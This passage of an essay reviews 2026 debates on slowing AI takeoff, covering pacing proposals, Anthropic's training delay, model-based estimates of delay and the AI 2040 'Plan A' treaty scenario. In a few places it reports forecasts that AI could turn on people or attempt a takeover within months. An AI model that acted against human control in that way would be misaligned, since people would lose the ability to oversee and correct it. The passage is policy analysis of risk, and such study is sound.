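2. It is more likely if AGI comes soon. Only a few companies are at the frontier, they are all Western, and most of them take AI risk seriously, so they could agree to slow down. There is also little unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful AI directly and governments can see what they need to regulate.
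4. People can get through such a takeoff safely, with help from AI and an agreement to slow down once tests show that AI is dangerous.

Two readers have put numbers on the third step. One guessed that a six-month pause today would shorten takeoff by about three months, since computers would keep improving during the pause and AI would then advance faster. On that estimate, the pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. The other guessed that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff is worth ten months now. If so, the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of 30. But nobody has measured either figure, and the second assumes that people would spend the later months on safety rather than racing.

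A reader also objected that no company can choose a slow takeoff, because speed depends mostly on the technology. Another replied with an example of two possible worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and people have a 1 percent chance of survival if companies don't hurry and none if they do. In the second, unused computing power largely determines the speed of takeoff, and hurrying raises the chance of survival from 5 to 50 percent. If both worlds are equally likely, hurrying gives a 25 percent chance of survival and waiting gives 3 percent. With these numbers, hurrying is better even if the second world is only 3 percent likely. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed jump from 5 to 50 percent, which the argument needed to establish.

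The second step has become less plausible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's judgement that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so an agreement among a few Western companies would not gain much time. Kokotajlo notes that the world's computing power for AI has been growing exponentially, so a company that hurries to leave little of it unused would also have to stop adding more. Another reader of the essay suggested limiting chip production directly. Chipmaking relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few of them could slow it for everyone. That would address the problem of unused computing power without anyone having to hurry.

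The argument that building AI quickly is the safe choice also suits AI companies' interests. That doesn't make it wrong, but one reader expected governments and the public to dismiss it as motivated reasoning.

### Postponing a takeoff and stretching it

By mid-2026 many people inside AI companies wanted a way to slow takeoff down. In July more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It explains that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman too had discussed the "need" to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although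 all would be better off if everyone stopped.

Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare the means of coordinating later, and did not ask for slower development right away. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to braking, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Pacing in this sense is meant to prevent a fast takeoff while ordinary progress continues.

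In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants companies to slow down, and he describes two measures that affect a takeoff differently. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

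Suppose a takeoff would otherwise run from January 2028 to January 2029. A six-week delay to everything would move both dates to mid-February, and the takeoff would still last a year. People would have six more weeks to prepare, but no extra time with dangerous AI before superintelligence. A wait between model generations recurs with each generation, so it delays the end of the takeoff more than the beginning.

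Anthropic's delay may postpone takeoff by less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The company has delayed one training run but not the rest of its research. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, warns that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", because researchers keep finding better methods and can use them all in the next run. The next model might then be a bigger step up from the last, which would be a problem for anyone relying on small steps.

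Estimates for the waiting period are larger. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to calculate the effect on superintelligence. The first two columns of results are Lifland's, and the third is theirs:

| Wait before each new model does AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
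|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The longer wait stretches takeoff by roughly one and a half to three months between the first two milestones. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is not larger because research continues during each 60-day wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If research stopped during each wait, and six generations of AI separated automated research from superintelligence, the waits would add almost a year. Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland's figures are also generous, because they are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every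 small improvement to a model.

All of these estimates come from one model, whose authors are very uncertain about takeoff speed. The estimates also measure only lost time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI to making it safer, which could matter more than a few weeks of delay.

Olle Häggström, who writes a newsletter about AI risk, doesn't think slowing down is enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait he thought it was closer to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. The comparison is fair if developers can't tell how close they are to dangerous AI. But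 a driver who sees the edge 30 metres ahead can stop in time at 50 and not at 90, so if tests give some warning, a large enough slowdown could help, though slowing to 85 probably wouldn't.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a much more ambitious plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Larsen told Axios (*First look*) that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

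Plan A therefore postpones superintelligence by holding AI at the level of top human experts, which it reaches in the mid-2030s, for as long as researchers need to work on alignment. The economy does not slow down. In the scenario, output grows by about 85 percent in 2032–33, and countries limit growth to one doubling a year. Even if output had grown by only 3 percent a year before 2032, it would have doubled over four years before it first doubled in one, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. The roughly five years from expert level to superintelligence would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

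The first three of the plan's four principles are to buy time, to make AI research public so that outsiders can check what companies are doing, and to let many companies and countries catch up with the leaders. The third is meant to guard against a small group taking power. It deliberately creates more projects to supervise, but shared research and mutual inspection should make each of them safer than a secret project.

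The fourth principle is that governments must be able to reverse the growth in computing power. Kokotajlo expects that if they stopped the race just before recursive self-improvement and the deal later collapsed, companies would resume with 10 or even 100 times more computing power than before. Takeoff would then be faster than without a deal. The plan is to destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. This addresses the worry about unused computing power, but it may be the hardest promise to keep, because whole economies would by then depend on those data centres.

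Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A. Under current conditions, he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people. The difference suggests that he expects the plan to reduce the risk a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction would come from slowing down, because Plan A also includes transparency, inspections and limits on concentrated power. Its authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

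Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much AI development needs to slow down, mainly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down only in the US would not provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he believes that companies can build AI safely without stopping.

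A deal in 2029 might also come too late. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that without a slowdown superintelligence could arrive by early 2028, partly because METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up research ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. He thinks that in many futures, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports a similar view from Christiano, who in November saw an AI takeover as possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. A takeover that soon would come long before world output had doubled over four years, so it would not follow the slow takeoff that Christiano described in 2018.
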